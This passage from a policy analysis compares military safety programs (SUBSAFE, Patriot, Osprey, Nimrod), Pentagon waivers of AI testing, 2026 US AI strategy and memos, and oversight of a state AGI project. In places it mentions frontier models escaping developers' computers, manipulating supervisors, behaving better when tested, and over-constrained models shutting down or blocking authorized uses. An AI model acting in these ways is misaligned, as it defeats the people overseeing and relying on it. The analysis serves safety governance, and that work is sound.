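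The danger had built up over decades. The Nimrod entered service in 1969 with a duct that carried hot air between its engines. In the late 1970s, engineers added a cooling system that used more of this hot air. They fitted refueling equipment in a hurry during the Falklands War of 1982 and made it permanent in 1989. These changes let escaping fuel reach metal hot enough to ignite it.

The safety case was a chance to notice this. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team produced it between 2001 and 2005, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

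BAE handed over its part of the work with about 40 percent of the hazards still open and about 30 percent unclassified, but gave the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards without proper analysis. The assessors had listed the area where the fire probably began, but they treated a fuel leak there as Improbable even though Nimrods leaked fuel regularly. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports.

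Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, writing its safety case becomes a clerical task. The assumption persisted even after a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 and damaged the structure around it. The people responsible for the safety case did not see what this implied about the design.

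The ministry's years of cuts and restructuring after a 1998 defense review made matters worse. Haddon-Cave found that attention shifted from airworthiness to savings. The Pentagon recently made cuts to its own testing office, and Nimrod is a good reason to watch for the same shift there, though the cuts don't prove it will happen.

In a 2011 paper on safety cases, Leveson argued that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look instead for ways it could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but shorten it, involve the people who operate the aircraft, and rename it a "risk case". Britain also set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, giving one regulator responsibility for the safety of all military flying, and made named senior officers personally answerable for risks to life.

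A safety case for an AI model could fail in the same way, even though software did not cause this accident. High benchmark scores and millions of satisfied users could lead assessors to assume the model was safe, as 30 years of flying did with the Nimrod. The model would also be harder to check than the aircraft, where an inspector could open a panel and see how close the fuel was to the duct.

### Why one program held and the others slipped

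The four cases differ on several points that affect whether a safety process can work:

| | Stability of the design | Clarity of the hazard | Independence of the checker | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | High, and repairs inside the boundary require new evidence | High: water gets in, or the crew can't recover | High: engineers and auditors outside the program manager's control | Strong |
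| Patriot | The weapon was stable, but the war was unlike the one it was set up for | Mixed: the software had to decide what was a threat | Low during combat, when crews had little besides the system's own label | Weak before 2003 |
| V-22 | Fairly high, with no major midlife upgrade | High for the gears, lower for the total risk | Low: the program office managed its own list of risks | Weak until about 2024 |
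| Nimrod | Low over decades, as changes accumulated | High in hindsight, but the assessors dismissed it | Independent in name only | Weak until after the crash |

A stable design and a clear hazard evidently aren't enough to get a defect fixed. The Osprey's engineers understood the gear defect well and had years to deal with it. SUBSAFE's main advantage may be that unfinished safety work immediately limits how the Navy can use a submarine, which can't dive to full depth without its certification. Ospreys kept flying with the risk unresolved, and the delay had no consequences for the program until an aircraft crashed.

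Independent reviewers also need to examine the evidence and keep some power over the program. The Nimrod's outside adviser didn't read the reports, and outsiders reviewed the Osprey three times but had no power over the program after they left. SUBSAFE's engineers and auditors stay with a submarine throughout its life and can withhold approval. The operational test office also stays with a program but can't veto it, and the defense secretary decided the fate of the Sergeant York gun.

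SUBSAFE also has an easier job in some ways. It deals with one kind of disaster, which every submariner fears, and its engineers can measure most of what they need to know. A frontier model would be more like Patriot, because its makers can't foresee every situation it will face and much of the danger lies in the model's own judgments. The SUBSAFE method would work better for the equipment around the model than for the model itself. Engineers could certify, for instance, that a training computer has no outside network connection and that a shutdown switch works, and they could require new evidence whenever someone changes either one.

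## How much of the discipline can leaders waive when they want speed?

SUBSAFE works partly because the Navy won't let a submarine dive to full depth until its safety work is complete. Pentagon leaders in a hurry can loosen many other safeguards with a signature. How easily they can do so depends on whether the safeguard comes from a law, a presidential order, Pentagon policy, a contract or one official's permission.

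### Who can waive what

| Safeguard | Legal force | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tests and a report to Congress before full production of a major weapon | Statute | Congress; the secretary can also choose programs for the alternative test pathway, and new software programs qualify for it |
| Notice to Congress after a waiver of the autonomy review | Statute | Congress |
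| Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI | Presidential memorandum | The president |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Department directive | The deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need; the Pentagon can rewrite it |
| Rules on who accepts each level of risk | Department instruction | Pentagon leaders |
| Operational test rules for learned systems | Department manual | Pentagon leaders |
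| Hazard analysis and software tasks under MIL-STD-882E | Contract | The program office that writes the contract; buyer and developer can also tailor the tasks |
| Permission to run software on a military network | An official's decision under department rules | The official can attach conditions; Pentagon leaders can change the process |

Operational testing of major weapons is the hardest safeguard to remove, because it is required by a statute that nobody in the Pentagon can set aside. But Congress exempted new software programs from initial operational tests in December 2025, so the law would do little to slow the release of a model the Pentagon built itself.

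A program office can drop safeguards most easily by leaving the standard's tasks out of a contract, which requires no waiver or notice to Congress. Pentagon policy still requires the program manager to run a safety program, but Pentagon leaders can change that policy. They can also change the rule that only someone above the program manager can accept a Serious or High risk, which is probably the most valuable part of the process.

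The last safeguard in the table, an authorization to operate, is an official's signed decision that a system is secure enough for a particular network. It concerns break-ins and leaks much more than the quality of a model's advice.

Congress has mostly responded by demanding information. Together, three successive defense acts require briefings, yearly reports and waiver notices on autonomous weapons, according to *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The yearly reports run through 2029. Each waiver notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The Pentagon has 30 days to give notice, so a weapon might be in use before lawmakers learn of its waiver.

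A safeguard's legal force doesn't determine how long it lasts. The Navy set up SUBSAFE itself and has kept it for six decades, while the testing law didn't make the Army fix the equipment that was supposed to stop Patriot from shooting at friendly aircraft. A department policy can hold up if the people in charge believe in it, so their stated priorities matter.

### The January strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's (2026) strategy to become an "AI-first" force on January 9, 2026. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he wrote that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

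The sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth may have meant that the department should remove whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of test data or a queue for a laboratory, which would be good for safety. But his reference to "other policies" suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. In a speech that month, he said that barriers in testing and other areas were now "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

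The strategy requires the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Read literally, this power covers most of the safeguards in the table, including the rules on who signs for a risk. It presumably doesn't cover presidential orders. It's unclear whether it covers the autonomy directive, because that directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary. The strategy doesn't exempt any safety rules from the board's power or require the board to publish its decisions.

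The under secretary responsible for removing barriers to AI has a conflict of interest, because the same official would also have to decide when a test or review is worth the delay. The under secretary's office oversees developmental testing, and the under secretary is one of three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast seven flagship projects deploy their tools. One, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for work from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Future funding for AI tools is to depend mainly on how much they are used and how much they affect missions. The strategy doesn't require a count of errors, accidents or near misses. If a manager spent an extra month on testing, the next report would show the delay, but none of these measures would show a failure that the testing prevented.

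In the strategy, Hegseth claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was telling the department to accept some danger from models with unintended goals. But he didn't define the word, and elsewhere in the strategy "align" refers to agreement between policies, so he might only have meant that a project should go ahead before every office agrees with it. Basumallik and colleagues quote the claim as a sign of whether the Pentagon is likely to favor speed or security when the two conflict.

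Either meaning fits poorly with system safety, in which an official accepts one identified risk at a time. In that sentence, Hegseth accepts a whole class of risks in advance, for models that don't exist yet and uses that nobody has rated.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The strategy calls for arrangements with AI companies that let the Pentagon deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. It makes this a "primary procurement criterion", along with a model's objectivity, but sets no such criterion for reliability.

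There are sensible reasons to update quickly. A newer model may make fewer mistakes or resist attacks that work on the old one. But every update also raises the question of how much earlier test evidence still applies, and the amount of new work depends on where the model goes:

| Where the new version goes | Work required after the change | Could it fit into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Office chatbot | Mainly a security check; the operational test manual excludes generative AI | Yes, if officials can build on an earlier approval |
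| Weapon system that recommends targets to an officer | New safety assessment and realistic tests | Only with limited tests |
| Autonomous weapon | New safety assessment and tests, plus both senior reviews if the change goes beyond the original approval | Very unlikely |

Suppose the army headquarters receives a new version of the model that recommends artillery targets, and ten officers spend a month checking its recommendations. At ten minutes a check, they can complete 9,600 checks in 20 eight-hour working days. If they find no failures, they can use the 3/n rule to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 3,200. The model makes 720 recommendations a day, so a rate just below that limit would still produce a failure every four or five days. To rule out a rate above one in a million in the same month, the headquarters would need more than 3,000 officers.

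The officers could save time by running both versions on the same recorded cases and checking only those where the answers differ. If the versions agreed on 95 percent of the cases, 9,600 checks would cover 192,000 cases. This is a good way to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one, but it would miss every case in which both versions make the same mistake. The officers would also have to repeat the work for the next version.

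The 30-day target also conflicts with the security process, which by Courtney's estimate usually takes three to six months. Hegseth has already missed a deadline he set himself. According to Lopez, he said in the January speech that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil later that month, but it arrived on August 31.

Congress has set a much slower schedule for assessing models. The framework it ordered is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. If companies release a comparable new model every month or two, they will have released 12 to 24 between Hegseth's strategy and the 2028 deadline. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the long timetable could defeat the purpose of the assessments. Congress also left the Pentagon to decide what counts as adequate performance.

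The required assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those the Pentagon uses solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A frontier model still in training would be exempt however capable it was, and so would a finished model used by 50 war planners.

### What the president ordered in June

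President Trump's June 2026 memo on AI in national security, NSPM-11, is partly a counterweight to Hegseth's strategy. In it, the White House requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to have four properties:

- **Reliability:** it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
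- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and correct it.

Steerability is the most interesting of these properties for a frontier model. A model that has picked up unintended goals is not steerable by this definition, even if it never malfunctions, and MIL-STD-882E has no equivalent requirement. But the memo doesn't set a minimum level for any of the properties or explain how to measure them. No test yet exists that could show that a large language model is steerable in every situation that matters.

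The memo also calls for "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but it doesn't expressly require agencies to complete them before they use a system. An agency in a hurry could deploy a model, test it in use and argue that it had complied.

Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify or disable an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers would then know about changes to a model and could insist on new tests first. The provision also protects troops from losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but a company that discovered a dangerous flaw would need the government's agreement before shutting the model off.

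The memo set deadlines for several products that could give the four properties more substance:

| Product | Deadline | What would meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Updated autonomy directive | September 3 | A new version from the Pentagon |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | A policy with reporting requirements |
| AI test range | September 3 | A plan for advanced computing that includes a range, which would still need money from Congress |
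| Standard test methods | October 3 | Methods sent to two White House officials for review |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management | October 3 | A strategy with guidance on basic security practices |

The directive was apparently still overdue in early December. It is hard to judge whether agencies delivered the other products, because they don't have to make them public by the deadlines. They can send the test methods to the White House at a classified level and publish them later, only "where appropriate", so a lack of published methods would not prove that the agencies missed the date. An agency might also have met every deadline by planning a test range without building one.

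Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets Trump's memo as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The order of the memo's policies supports this reading, since rapid adoption comes before assurance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memo pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Even so, the memo's requirements for reliable and steerable AI are orders to the agencies, and Hegseth's department has to bring its policies into line with them. Their main weakness is that the next president can cancel them, just as Trump's memo replaced one from the Biden administration. The memo also gives nobody a right to sue if an agency ignores it.

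Congress has also required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to write policy on evaluating and reducing the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that as of the end of June no public record showed whether it existed. The committee's subject is closer to a defense-run frontier model than the subject of any existing safety rule, but the law requires it to meet only once every three months.

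### Does delay cost lives?

The Pentagon argues for speed on the grounds that waiting is dangerous too. If a tool would save soldiers, some of them may die while testers finish their reports. The White House memo describes AI as a way to protect troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. It also warns that competitors are deploying their own systems with little regard for human oversight.

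This is a serious argument, and an example shows when it succeeds. Suppose new software for spotting attack drones would save two soldiers a month, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that it has a flaw that would make the defenses shoot down a transport plane with 100 people aboard. If the software were fielded untested, the flaw would kill ten people on average. A six-month test that was certain to find the flaw would prevent those deaths, but twelve soldiers would die during the delay, so the test would do more harm than good. But a one-month test with an even chance of finding the flaw would prevent five deaths on average, while two soldiers would die during the delay.

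In this example, a short test is better than either immediate fielding or the full six-month test. If the flaw could kill 10,000 people, even the six-month test would be well worth the delay. Hegseth's strategy applies one answer to all systems, without requiring such estimates for each.

The safety discipline already allows for emergencies, since officials can sign to accept High risks and can waive the autonomy review. Both routes let the Pentagon field an imperfect weapon quickly while keeping a record of who accepted the risk. The danger to troops from delay is a good reason to use those routes, but a weaker reason to treat testing in general as an obstacle.

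Critics such as Senator Gallego reply that haste also harms people. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urges lawmakers to use the 2027 defense act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that officials will weigh the two properly if they have already been told that "speed wins".

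The Pentagon can best justify waiving duplicate approvals. When one service repeats a security check that another has finished, troops wait longer and the military learns little. Hegseth's strategy calls for the services to accept one another's approvals more quickly, and the Senate Armed Services Committee would standardize the security process across the services. These changes could save months without removing any test of how a model behaves.

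### What Congress might put into law

The same Senate committee's defense bill for 2027 would make several safeguards much harder to waive. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the review of autonomous weapons into law and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

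The last requirement would be hard to meet with a learned model. A program can record the images and reports the model received and what it recommended, but not why it recommended it. The model's own explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Even so, a record of the inputs would help investigators find out whether a bad strike began with outdated data.

The bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. That would give the office a clear role in AI, but the 2025 cuts left it with far fewer people, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has proposed reducing the office's budget by two-thirds. An understaffed office could approve tests it had no time to examine.

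One of the bill's best ideas is a new repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A failure that happens once in 20,000 uses may look like a fluke to the unit that sees it, but if five units reported it, engineers would have a pattern to investigate. Someone would still need the power to demand repairs, since the risk with the Osprey's gears was on record for years before the crash off Japan.

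The bill would also ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it for nuclear targeting. The committee still wants the military to adopt AI quickly. In its text, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and in its summary, it calls for the use of AI agents across the department "at scale and speed". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also has a section on "improving" the alternative pathway that lets programs skip initial operational tests.

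The safeguards have some support in both parties. They largely follow a proposal by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority included in its draft. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The Senate text offers much firmer protection than the less specific House version, which would require updates to the Pentagon's policies on AI and autonomous weapons that could either strengthen or weaken the rules.

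The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it. They had apparently not done so by early December, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the defense act by its Senate bill number. Congress passes a defense act nearly every year, so some version will probably become law. Negotiators could still drop the safeguards. If they keep them, the safeguards' effect would depend largely on whether the final text let officials waive the review for urgent need.

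The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who decides on risk. Vincent reports that its planners have until December 31 to consult Congress about giving it the power to buy weapons and some other powers of a military service. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary can't delegate a power that the law doesn't provide, so the testing statutes would still apply. But if the new command bought drones and also sent them into combat, the buyer could answer to the same commander as the users' representative, who must agree to a Serious or High risk.

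## Would these habits make a state AI project safer than a company?

A safeguard that a defense secretary can waive may still be stronger than one that a company wrote for itself. The leading AI companies work largely under their own safety frameworks, which list the capabilities each company considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. An executive order also required companies training the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes that order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary regime instead, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring,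 2026).

### Authority and information

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without the military taking over their laboratories. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

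Aschenbrenner's main argument is that a chief executive with superintelligence might have power similar to that of the armed forces, with far fewer restraints. The armed forces already have the physical power to overthrow the government, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain them. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

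He also expects a government to take hard choices more seriously. Suppose tests of a new model's goals give ambiguous results and a three-month delay might clear them up, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Competing companies would find it hard to wait unless they all agreed to, while a single project could give up some of its lead to work on safety. But Aschenbrenner is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to make such decisions.

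*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, draws on Leveson's work to list four conditions for controlling a dangerous process. The controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a sound understanding of how it behaves. A chain of command provides the first two. In Aschenbrenner's example, the official in charge can delay the next training run but can't tell what the model is trying to do. A chief executive wouldn't know either. Government control would make the decision-maker more accountable but wouldn't give them better information.

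### Safety beyond the model

Dobbe thinks AI needs system safety whoever builds it. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that much AI safety research looks only at the model and overlooks Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. A system can be safe even if one part is unreliable. For example, weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can fly safely because they get fresh measurements and train for surprises. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can judge safety without knowing the use, and that many safety-critical jobs call for simpler models.

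Dobbe's argument fits finished products better than models in training, which can be dangerous before anyone puts them to use. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might copy itself off its developer's computers, manipulate its supervisors or speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it. Analysts could still use Dobbe's approach if they treated the whole training center as the system, including its network connections, staff and the managers who decide when to continue training.

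A state AI project would need newer safety methods than most of the military uses. Leveson (2024), a leading expert in safety engineering, warns in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that older techniques are becoming less effective as software and autonomy spread. An AI project that copied current Pentagon practice would inherit techniques she wants to replace.

Her own method, STPA, has had some early success with AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. Mylius recommends it as a supplement to company safety frameworks and suggests that language models could do more of the analysis. That would save experts' time, but a model that helped analyze its own hazards would not be an independent checker.

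### Whose standards would win?

A state project might also pick up the AI industry's habits. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, argue that this is already happening. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that experts should estimate a risk and that society should decide, through democratic institutions, whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both and use a supposed arms race with China to justify the risks they choose.

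Their most convincing examples concern vocabulary. A safety case should show that a system meets an existing target, but in their reading, Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the target. In computer security, red-teaming means staging an attack to find out whether an organization notices and responds, while AI companies use the word for trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An official who sees familiar terms in a company's report may wrongly assume that the system has met familiar standards.

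Khlaaf and Myers West also object that claims such as "this model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe" come without numbers. Industrial safety engineers use numerical grades, the strictest of which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a system meets that grade for one fixed use. A company that promises to avoid catastrophe across all uses hasn't specified which trials would count as evidence.

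The Pentagon shares the blame for weak standards. Khlaaf and Myers West report that its Task Force Lima, responsible for a framework for evaluating generative AI, assessed general capabilities instead of following traditional defense practice. The Pentagon then created a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

Khlaaf and Myers West trust established military standards more than the Osprey's record justifies. They also dismiss concerns about models' own goals as speculative. That position has become harder to defend since researchers found models that misbehaved less when they recognized that they were being tested.

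### Haste and secrecy

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A race would then push governments to move researchers from controlling AI to making it more capable, and to build it quickly, in secret and without public input. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

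One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows a weakness in the military's system of signed risk acceptance. Suppose the US government sees a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of its superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead.

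An official could record that decision in full compliance with the rules by identifying the hazard, estimating the probability and signing, but would still be accepting a 10 percent chance of disaster for everyone on Earth. MIL-STD-882E requires a representative of the people exposed to a High risk to agree to it, and nobody in the Pentagon can represent the rest of humanity.

Katzke and Futerman think governments can avoid this choice through an agreement with inspections, because each would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other. Both their argument and the case for rushing are much weaker if AI improves gradually and several countries keep pace.

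Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are less sure which arrangement is safer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they compare one artificial general intelligence (AGI) project with several. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams within the project might still compete. The merger might also make a pause harder to defend politically if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China.

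Competition also has some safety benefits, which a merger would remove. Rival companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Officials could create internal checks to compensate, but Forethought points out that a project can abandon a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

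A defense-run project could exist alongside private companies that continued to build comparable models. The companies' researchers could still criticize the government's work, unless it was too secret for them to know about.

### Five functions compared

Like the military discipline, company frameworks set thresholds in advance and specify responses, which can include stronger safeguards or a halt to development. But in 2025 many thresholds were vague. Hastings-Woodhouse found that Anthropic had not yet specified the capabilities that would put a model at its fourth safety level, although the company expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response.

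| Function | Military practice | Company practice | Which suits a frontier model better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A required, structured search, with tools that reveal little about a learned model | Tests for listed capabilities; as of 2025, no detailed account of a structured search, according to Mylius | A combination: military method and company knowledge of the models |
| Risk acceptance | A named official signs, with higher rank for higher risk | The company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model meets them | Military |
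| Independent testing | A separate office with legal duties but less power over software | The company largely chooses its own tests | Military in principle, though its testers have little experience with language models |
| Incident reporting | A hazard record for the life of each system | Internal reports, and possibly a view of failures across many customers | Unclear, because either can keep its records from outsiders |
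| Power to stop | Officials can ground equipment; the test office cannot | Managers can halt training, but they lose money and time | Neither, if the person who can stop also wants to win the race |

The military's clearest advantage is in how it accepts risk. A company could adopt the same practice now, without state ownership, by publishing the name of the person who accepted each serious risk and the evidence that person saw.

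Governments also know how to send urgent warnings quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An AI project could use something similar if a model suddenly showed a dangerous ability. Faster delivery would not have helped the Osprey's crews, though, because the program office did not act on the gear warnings for years after receiving them.

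### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon, in a contract dispute with Anthropic, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to drop its objections to the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

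Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on safety grounds. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defense, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability, and he said the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance was that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

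The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither. According to the German broadcaster DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the military did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The Pentagon still insisted on "all lawful purposes", because it did not want a supplier to jeopardize critical operations. Fortune (2026) noted that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic said the Pentagon's compromise wording would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

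The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

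The appeals court also found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorized uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A reasonable fear can be mistaken, so the ruling doesn't establish that Claude would have blocked those uses.

Each side had identified a real hazard. Leveson's method treats a harmful action and a missing action as two ways for control to fail. If Claude ran a ship's defenses, it might fire on a friendly aircraft or refuse to fire on an incoming missile. Engineers could assess both hazards for a particular weapon and design against them. A contract that permits every lawful use does not require this work, even though a lawful use can be unsafe. A permanent ban on autonomous weapons would also rule them out without this work, but Amodei left room to reconsider as reliability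 improved.

A supplier's refusal is an imperfect safeguard, since voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and another company can take the contract. But Anthropic's refusal forced a public argument about reliability and surveillance that officials might otherwise have settled in private. Suppliers now have more reason to stay quiet. According to Crowell & Moring, President Trump's June memo on AI in national security directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies.

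### The government withdraws two models

On June 12, less than four months after the deadline, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the administration calls its framework voluntary.

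Supporters of government control can take some encouragement from this. The state stopped a frontier developer quickly without owning it, and the halt lasted only 19 days. A company in a race may release a model too early, so it helps to have an outside authority that can block the release, a power the Pentagon's own test office lacks.

But the power to halt a model also needs clear rules if it is to be used well. Export controls normally govern foreigners' access to a technology, not whether a model pursues the right goals. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI. Without published criteria, a developer can't know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell a justified halt from an arbitrary one. That matters especially here because the government was already in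 a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

In both episodes, one organization restrained another. If the Pentagon owned the project, there would no longer be a separate supplier, and the Commerce Department would have to act against another part of its own administration, where the president could overrule it. A state project would therefore need to create the outside checks that today's arrangement provides by accident, however badly.

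### Fitting the discipline to frontier models

The risk matrix needs severity levels above Catastrophic, perhaps for accidents that kill more than a thousand people, those that kill more than a million, and those from which humanity could not recover. A limit on each person's risk is not enough when everyone could die at once. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. If officials applied that limit to human extinction, they could accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of it every year. With eight billion people, that is an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and about a 1 percent chance of extinction in a century.

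Officials couldn't solve this just by demanding smaller probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person causes as many deaths on average as a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a million people, but testers would need about three trillion trials without a failure to support the second figure. For the highest levels, the project should rate the strength of its controls, as Leveson proposes, and refuse to continue if its strongest safeguards against disaster are training and procedures.

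The standard would need to give engineers tasks for finding unintended goals in a model, and to define hazards to include misuse by commanders as well as accidents. Analysts could then list "an official orders the model to compile files on peaceful protesters" as an unsafe action and look for ways to prevent it. They could recommend that two offices approve any such order, or that the model keep a record of it that neither office can erase.

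The Pentagon could order this analysis itself, but it could not reliably police its own leaders. Only Congress could close the gap in surveillance law that Amodei describes. The Arms Control Association says the Senate's defense bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than some rival Democratic proposals.

**Retesting.** The project should retest a model at regular intervals, whenever its training grows by a set amount, and whenever it shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. In 2025 companies measured growth by effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI tested at every twofold increase, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's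 two. The thresholds for reporting a capability should also be lower than those for stopping, so that a report comes well before the project has to stop.

Testers need the model at several stages of training, including versions without the safeguards that make it refuse requests. They also need their own computers. Six rounds of three million trials, at ten seconds a trial, would take one copy of a model about 50,000 hours. A large project could easily supply that much computing time, but its researchers would want the same machines. The June memo calls for a reserve of private AI experts, who could help with testing. Those experts should not test models built by their own employers.

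Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block new training runs. Staff could also trigger an emergency pause, and someone who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative. The board's role would be similar to that of SUBSAFE's independent engineers, as long as the people running the project could not dismiss its members.

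| Change | What the Pentagon could do alone | What would need a law |
|---|---|---|
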